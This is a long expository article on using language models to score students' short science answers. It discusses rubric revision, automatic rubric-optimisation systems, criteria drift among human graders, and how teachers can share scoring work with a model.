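| The question did not ask for what the rubric rewards | Several students write correct science that earns nothing, or leave out something the question never requested | The question and usually the rubric, followed by new answers |

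Hiding the scores matters because a reviewer who has just read a fluent explanation may be inclined to agree with it. Asking for the line can reveal a rule that two people share but never wrote down. On Q3, the scorers had agreed that each point needed its own piece of evidence. According to *Leveraging a human-in-the-loop, chain-of-thought prompting approach to generate feedback*, they didn't think to include this rule in the first prompt, and GPT-4 often awarded two points for the same phrase. Adding the rule largely solved the problem.

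*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) lists several recurring causes of disagreement between the AI and examiners in physics marking. Sometimes the AI misapplied the rubric by missing a required label or curve in a diagram. It also differed from the examiners on carried-forward errors, where a student gets a number wrong early on and then uses it correctly. A rubric can easily leave open how much credit the later steps deserve. In a few cases the AI awarded smaller fractions of a mark than the scheme allowed, which one extra sentence in the instructions might prevent.

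### The review of 22 disagreements

In their 2024 study, Cohn and colleagues reviewed all 22 disagreements between GPT-4 and the human scorer. The reviewer agreed with GPT-4's score in three of them, one about a science concept and two about reasoning.

The 22 cases match the number of mistakes GPT-4 made with the full prompt, out of 477 decisions on the test answers. If the human scorer was wrong in three of them, correcting those scores would lower GPT-4's error rate only from 4.6% to 4.0%. But 22 cases are too few to say how often the human scorer is at fault in such cases generally. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 3% to 35%.

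GPT-4 also didn't necessarily break a clear rule in the other 19 cases. The researchers noted causes including GPT-4's reliance on keywords and weaknesses in the Q2 rubric, but they didn't report how many cases each cause explained.

The published accuracies imply that one of the disagreements was on Q1, ten on Q2 and 11 on Q3. The researchers decided to rewrite Q2, although GPT-4 made about as many mistakes on Q3. Counting a model's mistakes is therefore not a reliable way to find a badly worded question. The three rounds that the human scorers needed and the students' answers were better evidence in this case.

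### Why the researchers decided to rewrite Q2

On Q2, one student wrote that Taylor's diagram did well at showing "the amount of absorption", and the scorers did not award the Arrow Size point. The size of the absorption arrow is one of Taylor's mistakes, but the student may still have understood that an arrow's size represents an amount.

*Leveraging a human-in-the-loop, chain-of-thought prompting approach to generate feedback* quotes a slightly longer answer, "The amount of absorption and runoff", which is harder to score. The runoff arrow is smaller than the rainfall arrow, so its size is acceptable, and the student gives one good example and one bad one. The rubric had a single point to cover both.

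GPT-4 gave the point to several answers like these. Cohn and colleagues don't quote its explanations, but the rubric's wording suggests a likely reason. A student earns the point by saying that the diagram does a good job of using arrow size to show the amount of water, and the student does connect an arrow with an amount. To refuse the point, a scorer has to do three things the rubric line doesn't mention: notice which arrow the student means, remember that its size is wrong, and decide that this outweighs what the student understood.

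The scorers had also been more generous on Q1. Some students wrote that a bigger arrow means more of something, without mentioning water. At first, only one scorer accepted these answers. The scorers then agreed to accept them because the question was mainly meant to show whether students knew that an arrow's size represents an amount. A student who knew this could therefore earn the point on Q1 but not on Q2.

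The researchers tried to correct GPT-4's scoring with a worked example, but this made other scores wrong. They don't report how many. One plausible explanation is that an answer that earns the point can differ by only a few words from one that doesn't. For example, "The arrows show how much water there is" would earn the point, while "the arrow shows how much water is absorbed" would not.

Even so, GPT-4's mistakes on this point fell from 12 of the 53 test answers with the rubric alone to three with the full prompt. The model had become better at reproducing a decision that students had no way of knowing about, but the question was no clearer to them. Someone who looked only at agreement might have missed this problem with Q2.

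Other answers also suggested that the problem lay in the question. Six students praised the diagram for showing a darker cloud where more rain was falling. One wrote that "they made the cloud dark" and earned a point for mentioning rain but none for the cloud. The darker cloud is a sensible answer to Q2 as worded. The researchers admit that they hadn't noticed many of the diagram's good features until students named them. Adding the cloud to the rubric would help these six students, but not a student who noticed something else the researchers hadn't expected.

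The reasoning points had a similar problem. In Q2, students were told only to explain their answer, while the rubric required a scientific principle. A student who justified an answer by describing the picture had explained it in the everyday sense. The researchers concluded that they should tell students what kind of reasoning to give and describe it better in the rubric.

Rewriting the rubric alone would have left students guessing, and rewriting the question alone would have left the scorers with a rule that didn't cover half-right answers. As an illustration only, a new version might read:

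> Some parts of Taylor's diagram are right and some are wrong.
>
> (a) Name one arrow that points the right way. Use what you know about water to explain why it should point that way.
>
> (b) Which arrow, absorption or runoff, has a size that could be right for the amount of rain that fell? Explain how you know.

For part (b), the rubric could give one point for choosing the runoff arrow, another for explaining that there can't be more runoff than rain, and none for choosing the absorption arrow. A student who wrote "the amount of absorption" would then lose the point for a reason that was clear from the question.

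This version has drawbacks. A student who guesses in part (b) gets the first point half the time, and the wording hints at the mistakes that Q3 asks students to find. The teacher also would not have learned from it that six students noticed the cloud. A teacher who only wants to know whether students can read the arrows could keep the old question and change the rubric to accept "the amount of absorption". The teacher would then need to rescore the existing answers but not collect new ones.

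### Errors with other causes

On the Rules and Debugging Tasks, both students and GPT-4 confused absorption with the absorption limit. Suppose a surface can absorb at most two inches of rain. If one inch falls, the surface absorbs one inch, which is less than the limit. If two or three inches fall, it absorbs two inches, which equals the limit. Absorption and the limit differ in only one of the three rules, so a student can confuse them and still be right most of the time.

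Cohn and colleagues suggest in *CoTAL* that the questions, rubrics and prompts should all make the distinction clearer. Adding definitions to the prompt is easy and carries little risk. Changing the question needs more care, because the confusion may be what the task should reveal. On the Rules Task, most students earned the points for conditions and runoff values but more often missed the three points for absorption. If they missed those points because they didn't understand the idea, the scores are right and the students need more teaching. A teacher could check by asking how much water soaks in when one inch of rain falls on a surface that can absorb two. A student who says "one inch" probably understands the idea and is only mixing up the terms.

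The Engineering Task answer about "other amounts of rainfall" is different, because both the rubric and the guidelines ruled out the 3 points that GPT-4 gave it. Rewriting the rubric further would probably achieve little, because the rule is already clear. If the error recurred, it might be better to make the model quote the student's comparison of Morgan's two tests, and to withhold the 3 points if there is none.

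GPT-4 made a similar error on Q3. One student wanted to "Show a bit of runoff going towards the stream" but didn't say to remove the arrow pointing uphill. The scorers had already decided that adding a correct arrow was not enough if the wrong one stayed, and the prompt included an example explaining this, but GPT-4 still gave the Runoff Direction point.

GPT-4 could also be too strict. On the Rules Task, a student correctly wrote that when rainfall equals the absorption limit, absorption should be set to the limit. GPT-4 found the right words in the answer and the right rubric line, but it marked the answer incorrect because the student "should set absorption equal to either rainfall or absorption limit", which the student had done. A teacher could score this answer without a clearer rule.

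The wording of the rule may still have played a part. This was the only one of the nine rules on which GPT-4 made more than one mistake with the full prompt, and the published totals imply that it accounted for three of the eight wrong subscores. Three mistakes are too few to be confident that the wording was the cause. The rule accepts either of two values, so listing them as separate correct answers might help, and it would not change what students have to know.

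### How far to trust the model's explanation

As in these examples, a model's explanation can sometimes help identify the cause of an error, at least for spotting a contradiction or a requirement that appears nowhere in the prompt. But the explanation is more text from the same model, and it may leave out whatever influenced the score. In their 2024 study, Cohn and colleagues also found cases where GPT-4 awarded a point without citing any evidence, even though every example of a deserved point in the prompt cited some.

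*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, even when the answer is correct. The paper examines this problem in the scoring of teaching from lesson transcripts. It compares the sentences that language models name as important with those identified by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a text raises or lowers a trained model's score. It then deletes the chosen sentences and measures how much the score changes, since removing an important sentence should change the score.

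A teacher can do something similar with short answers by changing the wording but not the science. One Q2 answer used "because" to describe the picture and got a reasoning point it didn't deserve. The teacher could replace "because" with a full stop and have the model score both versions several times. If the point usually disappears, the model is probably responding to the word. Deleting the whole clause would tell the teacher less, because a good grader might also change the score when part of an explanation is missing.

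Hua and colleagues report that the reasons accurate models give closely resemble those of human raters. This resemblance doesn't show that the models used those reasons to reach their scores, because a model can write the reason a teacher would give without having relied on it.

Comparing several explanations of the same answer can help in another way. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) groups a model's explanations by meaning and measures how varied they are with semantic entropy:

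$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the proportion of explanations in group $c$. If ten explanations all give the same reason, the entropy is 0. If five award the Arrow Size point because the student mentions an amount, and five refuse it because the absorption arrow is wrong, the entropy is 1. The study found that entropy rose with the amount of disagreement between human graders. It suggests combining the two signs:

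| | Human graders disagree | Human graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations vary | Have a person review the answer, or revise the rubric | The rubric may be unclear, or there may be several valid lines of reasoning |
| Explanations are consistent | Treat automated scoring as risky | Treat the answer as safe to automate |

The advice in the last cell is too optimistic. A model that always treats "because" as a sign of reasoning will give consistent explanations, but it can be consistently wrong about answers that human graders all agree contain no reasoning. Low entropy is reassuring only if the model's score also matches the human one. High entropy is more useful, because it can point a teacher to unclear rules before anyone has scored many answers.

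### When rewording helps and when it hurts

Most revisions may be small. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a university bioinformatics course where staff used a quarter of the written submissions to refine the rubrics. They compared the teaching assistants' scores with GPT-4o's, looked for systematic differences, reworded unclear criteria and ran the model again. Major changes were rare, and one round was often enough to correct most systematic errors. But staff reran the model on the same submissions that had guided the revisions, so the results don't show how well the new wording worked on others.

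*Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that finer-grained rubrics significantly improved a model's scoring on one set of university computing answers but made it worse on another. The paper suggests that models need detailed rules for questions they can't answer well themselves, but that such rules hinder scoring on easier questions. This explanation is a guess based on two datasets, but the mixed results are a good reason to compare the old and new rubrics before adopting the more detailed one.

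Simply telling a model that overscores to be strict is riskier still. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested a short "strict grader" instruction on 17 open models marking computer-science exams. With this instruction, 14 models had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of those stopped grading altogether. The researchers traced these failures to two sentences about withholding credit. One of them, "never give partial credit", by itself made two of the three models they examined stop grading. It is safer to name the specific answer that should not get the point.

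### Rescoring and retesting after a revision

After a rubric changes, earlier scores may not mean the same thing as new ones. If a teacher decides halfway through a pile to give a point for the darker cloud, students whose answers were scored earlier miss a point that later students receive. The teacher has to rescore the earlier answers, including the examples in the prompt, since an example scored under the old rule would contradict the new rule.

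The model should rescore each answer in a new conversation. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, used Grok and GPT to grade 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course. When the models graded in one continuing conversation, their grading moved steadily away from the human experts' scores. A teacher who corrects a scoring rule at the end of a long chat could therefore introduce a new inconsistency.

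Comparing answers with a few benchmark answers may also help. *CoGrader* (2025) tested a tool that regrades project reports against benchmark reports chosen by the instructor. Instructors rated the new scores as more reliable than the model's first ones, but their ratings don't show how accurate the scores were.

A revised rubric, like a revised prompt, needs a fresh test set. If only the rubric changes, people can create that set by scoring other existing answers with the new rubric. If the question changes, the existing answers can't be used, so testing has to wait until another class answers the new question.

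A new model version is another reason to test again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared how severely 12 models scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Severity changed by more than chance would explain in all five comparisons between versions of a model, with differences of up to 133 points on a 0-to-1,000 scale. A rule worded to offset one version's generosity could therefore make the next version too harsh. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five comparisons, so an ordinary agreement check would usually have revealed the problem.

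### Rubrics that become easier to score

Repeated revision can also change what a rubric measures. A teacher who rewords rules to improve agreement will tend to favor wording that the model can check easily. For Q2, a rule that gave the Arrow Size point to anyone who wrote "arrow size" might produce almost perfect agreement, but it would reward students who used the phrase without understanding it.

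An extreme version of this occurs in AI training. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that another model used to judge answers. Over time, the share of criteria that were only a vague label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, while the share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. Some of this made the rubrics clearer. But in mathematics, a single criterion containing the expected answer came to carry 80% of the weight, "transforming proof verification into answer checking". A student with the right number but a bad proof would score well under such a rubric.

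A teacher revising a few rules by hand faces the same kind of risk as a program rewarded for rubrics that separate good answers from bad ones, though under much less pressure. One safeguard is to write down what each point is supposed to show before revising the rule, as evidence-centered design requires. The teacher can then write two test answers, one that uses the expected words without understanding and one that shows understanding in unusual words. If the new rule gives the point to the first and not the second, it is testing for keywords, even if scores agree closely.

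### Changing one's mind while grading

People's standards also change as they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine software and machine-learning practitioners use a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. Most judged how well GPT-3.5 had picked out the names of well-known people and things from tweets.

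Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, but the tool required them to start a new round to do so. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by requiring every item on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model fell short, they wanted to require only that most items were. One of these two also gave some outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Although the participants needed criteria to grade outputs, they had to grade some before they knew what their criteria were.

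The two kinds of change should be treated differently. Adding the darker cloud to Q2 would be a new criterion, prompted by a good idea that the rubric's writers had missed. Accepting "most" instead of "all" could be a sensible correction or a lower standard adopted because the work was disappointing. A teacher who relaxes a rule after reading 20 vague answers should ask whether those answers show the understanding the point is meant to reward. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to instructors updating their rubrics as they see more student work, and note that a change may require regrading.

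The closest test with teachers is in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024). The participants included five licensed mathematics teachers, who wrote criteria for judging a language model's tutoring. The teachers first saw only the request to the model, such as one for a hint on an algebra problem. They then read three responses and added to or refined their criteria.

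Before reading the responses, the teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.8 each. Criteria about identifying the student's errors fell from an average of 0.8 each to none. The teachers also responded to faults they saw. For example, one added that a response should stop after the first step, since the student didn't need the rest yet. The researchers ask whether such changes are real improvements or a kind of overfitting to the responses that people happened to see. They couldn't tell, because the study had no independent measure of which criteria were better.

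It also doesn't directly test rubric revision, because the teachers judged a model's tutoring rather than students' answers. In a direct test, teachers would write a rubric, score students' answers and then revise the rubric, with only half of the teachers seeing a model's scores and explanations. This would show whether the model's output helps teachers find unclear rules or shifts their standards towards the model's.

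### What teachers did in the SPICE studies

Teachers had a smaller part in finding and correcting scoring errors than phrases such as "educator-in-the-loop" suggest. In the study of Q1 to Q3, an education researcher wrote the rubric in consultation with classroom teachers, then scored the answers with a computer scientist. The "educator" in *Leveraging a human-in-the-loop, chain-of-thought prompting approach to generate feedback* was one of its authors, a learning scientist with teaching experience. Cohn and colleagues deliberately left the rubric unchanged while they corrected the 2024 prompts, so their study didn't test revising it.

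For the later tasks, teachers helped design the questions and rubrics, but researchers did the scoring and wrote the prompts. Two teachers, each with more than 20 years' experience, reviewed GPT-4's scores and explanations for some answers about Taylor's diagram. Both found the scoring accurate. One also took the assessment, scored 6 out of 9, and felt that GPT-4 had correctly identified the mistakes. The teachers' suggestions were mostly about what feedback the model should give, not how particular rules were worded. *CoTAL* left testing whether the resulting changes improved anything to later work.

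The later paper, *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, 2025), used revised questions, rubrics and prompts with 104 sixth-graders in Nashville, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The researchers looked for recurring mistakes in 20 answers per task. They found no pattern on the rules and debugging tasks, so they changed nothing there. On the engineering task, they clarified the rubric and added an example. The table shows the results on 50 test answers to the engineering task, with the number of wrong scores calculated from the published accuracy.

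| Prompt for the engineering task | Wrong scores out of 50 | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and rubric, no examples | 9 | 0.897 |
| Two scored examples added | 11 | 0.807 |
| Reasons added to the examples | 11 | 0.849 |
| Rubric clarified and another example added | 7 | 0.906 |

The last step looks helpful, but it combined a clearer rubric with a new example, so the study can't separate their effects. The final prompt also made only two fewer mistakes than the one without examples, which could easily be chance.

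Comparisons with the earlier study are even less certain. On debugging, QWK for the total score rose from 0.779 with the best GPT-4 prompt to 0.923 with GPT-4o and no examples. The revised materials may explain part of the increase, but the model and the students had also changed. On the engineering task, 63% of students scored 0 in the earlier study, compared with 12% in the later one. Better teaching, a clearer question or a more generous rubric could each explain this drop.

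A fair test of a new rubric would have both people and the same model score the same unseen answers under the old and new versions. For a rewritten Q2, researchers could give the old question to a random half of the students and the new one to the rest, then interview some from each group about what they understood. If the new question worked, its scores would match the interviews more closely than the old question's scores. That match matters more than whether GPT-4 agreed with the scorers more often.

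## Software that rewrites the rubric and asks people for help

To correct a prompt by hand, a person reads the model's mistakes, works out what caused them and writes a better instruction. In automatic prompt optimisation, a language model does this work. The software scores answers that people have already scored, has the model propose new instructions based on the mistakes, and keeps the instructions that bring its scores closest to the human ones.

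### How GradeOpt revises its guidelines

*A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced GradeOpt, one of the first such systems for short answers. It uses GPT-4o in three roles, each with its own prompt. The grader scores answers, the reflector explains the grader's mistakes, and the refiner rewrites the guidelines.

Experts write the question, the key concept and the scoring rubric, and the software leaves all three alone. It edits only an extra list of "adaptation rules", which starts out empty:

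1. The grader scores a batch of 64 answers and gives its reasons.
2. The software finds the answers whose scores differ from the human ones and draws groups of eight from them.
3. The reflector explains each mistake and suggests a rule, one to three sentences long, that would prevent it.
4. The refiner adds, edits or removes adaptation rules.
5. The software tries the new guidelines on separate validation answers and keeps the four versions with the best kappa.
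6. It repeats this up to three times per batch, for up to five batches, and stops early if the results stop improving.

Half of each new batch is random. The other half consists of answers similar to those that the grader got most confidently wrong, because a model rarely finds the right rule at the first attempt and needs to see similar mistakes again. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, so the software can compare them:

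$$\text{misconfidence} = \frac{\text{probability of the likeliest wrong score}}{\text{probability of the human score}}$$

If the human score is 2 and the grader gives a probability of 80% to a score of 1 and 15% to a score of 2, misconfidence is 80/15, or 5.3. If the probabilities are 50% and 45%, it is only 1.1. The published formula divides the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which would reverse the ranking of these two answers. This is probably a slip, since the researchers describe larger values as marking harder answers. They compared choosing answers by misconfidence with choosing them at random on only one question. Choosing by misconfidence always took three rounds to reach the best guidelines, while random choice took two to four, so misconfidence made the process more predictable but not clearly faster.

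The reflector's instructions assume that the human score is right. The reflector therefore can't conclude that the human scorer made a mistake or that the question was unclear, both of which a person sorting disagreements would consider. If the human scores contain a recurring mistake, GradeOpt may write a rule that reproduces it.

### GradeOpt's results and whose answers it scored

Most of GradeOpt's evidence comes from tests of teachers' knowledge, not from students' science answers. One dataset has 229 to 265 answers to each of eight questions about teaching mathematics, scored from 0 to 2. The other has 252 high-school students' explanations of electrical interactions, with 11 separate pass-or-fail scores.

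The researchers compared GradeOpt with two smaller trained models, with GPT-4o using only the experts' guidelines, and with Automatic Prompt Optimization (APO). APO is an earlier general-purpose method that also rewrites prompts based on a model's criticism of its errors. The two smaller models often gave nearly everyone the same score. The table shows averages of the published results for GradeOpt, GPT-4o and APO.

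| | GPT-4o, experts' guidelines only | APO | GradeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers, accuracy | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| Teachers' answers, kappa | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Students' science answers, accuracy | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| Students' science answers, kappa | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

APO also achieved most of GradeOpt's improvement over the experts' guidelines, so most of that improvement came from automatic revision in general. On the students' answers, GradeOpt's advantage over APO was less than one extra correctly graded answer in a test set of about 50.

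Some of the student results also depend on very few informative answers. On one of the 11 scores, only seven of the 252 students belonged to the less common category, so the test set probably had one or two of them, and GradeOpt's perfect kappa there means little. On another, GradeOpt was 78% accurate, but giving every student the more common score would have been about 90% accurate.

### A guideline before and after revision

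One question for teachers showed a student's work on the heights of objects and the lengths of their shadows, and asked what the student was likely to understand about the relationship. Chu and colleagues give an example of a rule that the refiner edited, paraphrased here:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| An answer with explicit evidence earns 1 point. Example: saying that the student understands unit rates. | An answer with explicit evidence earns 1 point. Example: saying that the student may only partly understand proportionality. One teacher's answer, that the student's work "makes sense only if there is a proportional relationship", counts as mentioning limited or partial understanding without going into depth. |

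The researchers call the old wording misleading and the new wording clearer. But the teacher quoted in the new rule didn't mention limited or partial understanding. The rule may still help GPT-4o match the human score, but the reason it gives for that score is false.

The refiner also added a rule based on one answer, in which a teacher explained that the proportions were equal because the shadows fell at the same time and the sun was at the same angle. The expert had given this answer 2 points and GPT-4o had given it 1. Under the new rule, any similar explanation earns 2 points "even if it lacks specific evidence from the student's work", although the question asked teachers to base their answer on that work. The expert may have had a good reason for being generous to this teacher, but the rule applies to every similar answer.

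### Revising one kind of error at a time

GradeOpt can put very different mistakes into the same revision. Suppose a grader gives an undeserved point to students who write that "the arrows" should change direction, and withholds a deserved point from students who write "run off" as two words. A model fixing both at once might produce a vague rule about accepting answers whose meaning is clear. That rule could help with the spelling but make the mistake about the arrows more common.

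Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this weakening of the guidelines "rule dilution" in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*. Their system, CARO, starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts the answers with each combination of human and model scores. Answers that humans scored 2 but the model scored 1 are counted separately from those that humans scored 1 but the model scored 2.

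In each round, CARO works on up to four of the most common kinds of mistake. For each kind, the reflector gets examples of the mistake, correctly scored borderline answers for comparison, and the full table of errors. The refiner then writes a few rules for that mistake alone and is instructed not to interfere with the other fixes. The software tests the fixes both separately and combined.

One test question asks how a peregrine falcon sees a pigeon. A full explanation has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, the light reflects off it, the reflected light enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two steps should get 2 out of 4, but the grader gave 24 such answers a 1, which accounted for more than half of its mistakes. CARO added a rule giving a 2 to any answer with at least one correct step. This reduced the 24 mistakes to four, but nine answers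 that deserved a 1 now got a 2. A later rule kept vague statements about "seeing" at 1, which reduced those nine mistakes to five without undoing the earlier improvement. Kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55 over four rounds.

Read literally, the rule about one correct step gives a complete answer only a 2, because a complete answer also contains at least one correct step. The grader didn't correctly give any answer a 3 until the fourth round.

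The researchers tested CARO and GradeOpt with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o. Each cell shows average accuracy and kappa:

| | Experts' rubric only | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students' science answers | 58%, 0.25 | 75%, 0.43 | 90%, 0.55 |
| Teachers' answers on mathematics teaching | 51%, 0.27 | 65%, 0.44 | 72%, 0.53 |
| Five elementary science questions | 44%, 0.14 | 71%, 0.54 | 73%, 0.59 |

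It isn't clear who answered the elementary science questions. Chu and colleagues say elementary students did, but *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same dataset as a test of teachers' knowledge. Both papers report five questions with 199 to 434 answers each. The falcon example may therefore show how well the software scores teachers rather than students.

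CARO's large gain in accuracy on the high-school answers should also be interpreted with caution. On one of the 11 scores, accuracy rose from 27% to 90% while kappa fell from 0.01 to −0.02. The grader had probably started giving nearly every answer the most common score, and it was still no better than chance at identifying the exceptions. The choice of model also mattered. GradeOpt with GPT-4o had reached 92% accuracy and a kappa of 0.66 on this dataset, better than CARO with GPT-4o-mini, although the two studies may have used different test answers.

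Separating the mistakes probably helps, but the study doesn't isolate its effect, because CARO also differs from GradeOpt in its examples and in how it chooses which versions to keep. A fix for a single kind of mistake produced the best final guidelines 93% of the time, but picking at random would favour a single fix up to 80% of the time, because a round can offer four such fixes and only one combined version. CARO more clearly saves money, costing about $2 per question compared with about $5 for GradeOpt.

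### Putting questions to an expert

Neither system can ask an expert what an unclear phrase meant, so it can only guess from the scores. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) added a way to ask in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*. Their system, GradeHITL, follows the same cycle as GradeOpt but also has GPT-4o write questions about the rubric and the scored examples. These might be about what a term in the rubric means, what a detail in an answer means, or whether an answer goes far enough to satisfy the key concept.

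The software ranks the questions by how confident the grader was in the scores that prompted them. Questions about the least certain scores go to a person first. In the experiment, one grading expert answered the top-ranked questions and a language model answered the rest.

GradeHITL then tests each question-and-answer pair by adding it to the prompt, and discards the pair if it leads the grader to wrong scores. Whenever the reflector analyses mistakes, a small selector trained on other questions picks two of the remaining pairs to give it.

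All 1,376 answers in this study came from teachers responding to six questions about teaching mathematics. None came from students. The averages below use the published results for each question:

| | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GradeOpt, no questions to an expert | 79.5% | 0.60 |
| GradeHITL, pairs chosen at random | 79.5% | 0.63 |
| GradeHITL, pairs chosen by the trained selector | 82.0% | 0.67 |

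The answers made no difference to average accuracy when the pairs were random, but accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points when the selector chose them. That is about one more correct score per question in test sets of roughly 46 answers.

The results also don't separate the expert's answers from the language model's, so we can't tell how much the expert contributed. A fairer test would run the system once with only the expert's answers and once with only the model's. The idea still has promise, because a person can explain a decision that the scores alone don't reveal. For example, the SPICE scorers could have said in one sentence that they accept a general mention of design constraints.

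### The work that automatic revision saves

These systems save people from diagnosing errors and writing rules, but people still have to score the answers. GradeOpt used about 180 to 210 scored answers per question to develop its guidelines, not counting the test set. That is about one answer from each student in eight classes of 26, and about as many as Cohn and colleagues used in 2024 when they corrected prompts by hand. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues needed 200 scored essays in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), and they describe this as a possible barrier to wider use.

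A teacher with 40 scored answers could run the same kind of software, but with much less data. Even GradeOpt chose between versions of its guidelines using only about 25 validation answers, so a single answer could change a version's accuracy by four percentage points. Software that tries dozens of versions on so few answers will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

GradeOpt's guidelines did worse on new answers. Chu and colleagues collected more than 1,300 further teachers' answers to each of two questions and tested the old guidelines on them:

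| Accuracy | Original test answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| First question, experts' guidelines | 85% | 67% |
| First question, GradeOpt's guidelines | 92% | 70% |
| Second question, experts' guidelines | 72% | 75% |
| Second question, GradeOpt's guidelines | 91% | 82% |

On the first question, both GradeOpt's guidelines and the experts' did much worse, so the new answers were probably harder to score or the human scorers had applied a different standard. On the second question, only GradeOpt's guidelines did worse, which looks more like overfitting, although the original test set had only about 53 answers. On both questions, GradeOpt's guidelines still beat the experts', but by much less than before.

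GradeOpt can warn users about this by checking whether the grader is less confident on new answers than on the training answers. The check flagged the first question, and revising the guidelines with 100 newly scored answers raised accuracy from 70% to 78%. The check didn't flag the second question, despite the nine-point drop.

A revision can also make correct scores wrong while fixing others. Pu and colleagues recommend counting both. In their essay-scoring example, the same edit fixed 41 scores and broke 10 when it followed one earlier change, but fixed 7 and broke 23 when it followed another. A teacher can make the same count in a spreadsheet after any revision, whether a person or a model wrote it.

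Their own system, RubricWorld, predicts these effects before testing an edit. With GPT-5-mini, it scored the disputed elementary science answers with 81% accuracy, compared with 83% for GradeOpt and 73% for the original rubric, so automatic revision can still help a newer model. The paper's results on a public set of school answers are less useful, because GPT-5-mini started at 8% accuracy on a question with four possible scores, well below random guessing. Something other than the rubric was probably wrong with that set-up.

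### Whether a teacher would accept the new rules

Teachers can read a revised rubric, unlike the internal numbers of a trained classifier. Harada and colleagues found that their software tended to add bold type, summary tables and rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Each rule is easy to follow, but a long list of rules written in response to individual mistakes can be hard to check for contradictions.

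Some additions concern the model's habits rather than the students' work. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), an essay-scoring prompt written by GEPA, another prompt optimiser, instructs the grader not to give 'mid-range or "safe" scores' and to make clear distinctions between levels. A teacher could understand this instruction but object to it, because a partly correct answer often deserves a middle score.

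Higher agreement with human scores doesn't necessarily mean the new rules are better. In the study by Harada and colleagues, a one-line rubric containing only an instruction to rate from 1 to 6 reached a QWK of 0.48 on one set of essays after automatic revision. The detailed human rubric reached 0.26 without revision and 0.46 with it. So the software could work out useful criteria from the human scores alone. But those criteria describe what earned points in the past, which may not be what the teacher wants to assess.

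Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, found a similar mismatch on ten school questions. On four of them, a small open model agreed less with human scorers when given the experts' rubric than when given no rubric. Rubrics written by software that learned from scoring errors usually worked better than the experts' rubrics. The researchers attribute this to rubrics that suit the model, not to "objectively superior rubrics".

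Their worst result shows how revising a rubric can change what it measures. One question required a holistic judgment of how critical the student's stance was, but in one run the software replaced that judgment with a count of specific elements. The number of answers that deserved 0 but got 1 fell from 51 to 9, while those that deserved 1 but got 0 rose from 11 to 82. QWK on the test answers fell from 0.53 to 0.48, even though the software accepted only revisions that improved agreement on its validation answers. A teacher reading the new rubric might have noticed that the holistic judgment was missing.

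For a single class, revising the rubric by hand is usually more practical, because the teacher has to read many of the answers anyway and can decide what each point should mean. Automatic revision makes more sense for a publisher or school district that already has hundreds of scored answers and can pay someone to review the rules. None of these studies asked classroom teachers whether they would endorse the rules the software wrote.

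A reviewer can check a rule by imagining how to explain it to a student who lost a point. "You didn't mention anything that happens to the light" is a fair explanation for the falcon question, but for the shadow question, the reviewer would have to point to words that the person never wrote.

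## Dividing the scoring between teacher and model in class

Even a well-tested model grader gets some answers wrong, so a teacher who uses one has to decide which answers to read. There are four main ways to share the work:

- The model proposes every score, and the teacher confirms or changes each one.
- The teacher checks a random sample of the model's scores.
- The teacher scores only the answers that the software picks out as doubtful.
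- The teacher scores everything first, and the model acts as a second reader.

### Time spent and errors left

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had the open model Qwen 2.5 judge whether SciEntsBank answers were correct, and about 23% of its judgments were wrong. At that rate, it would misjudge about 27 of 120 students' answers to a one-point question.

The table below also relies on guesses about the teacher's speed and accuracy. Scoring an answer takes one minute, and the teacher gets one in 20 wrong. Checking a score already on the screen takes half a minute, and the teacher notices two out of three of the model's errors.

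| Arrangement | Answers the teacher reads | Teacher's time | Wrong scores left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | None | 27 |
| Random sample | 17 | 17 minutes | 24 |
| Doubtful answers only | 17 | 17 minutes | 20 |
| Teacher confirms every score | 120 | 1 hour | 9 |
| Teacher alone | 120 | 2 hours | 6 |
| Teacher first, model as second reader | 120, then 29 again | About 2½ hours | 2 |

In the last row, the model repeats two of the teacher's six mistakes, so comparing their scores can't reveal those two. The teacher rereads the 29 answers where the scores differ and settles each one correctly.

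If a more accurate model got only 6% of scores wrong, it would make about seven errors on its own, roughly as many as the teacher would alone. A teacher who then spent an hour confirming every score would remove only about five of them.

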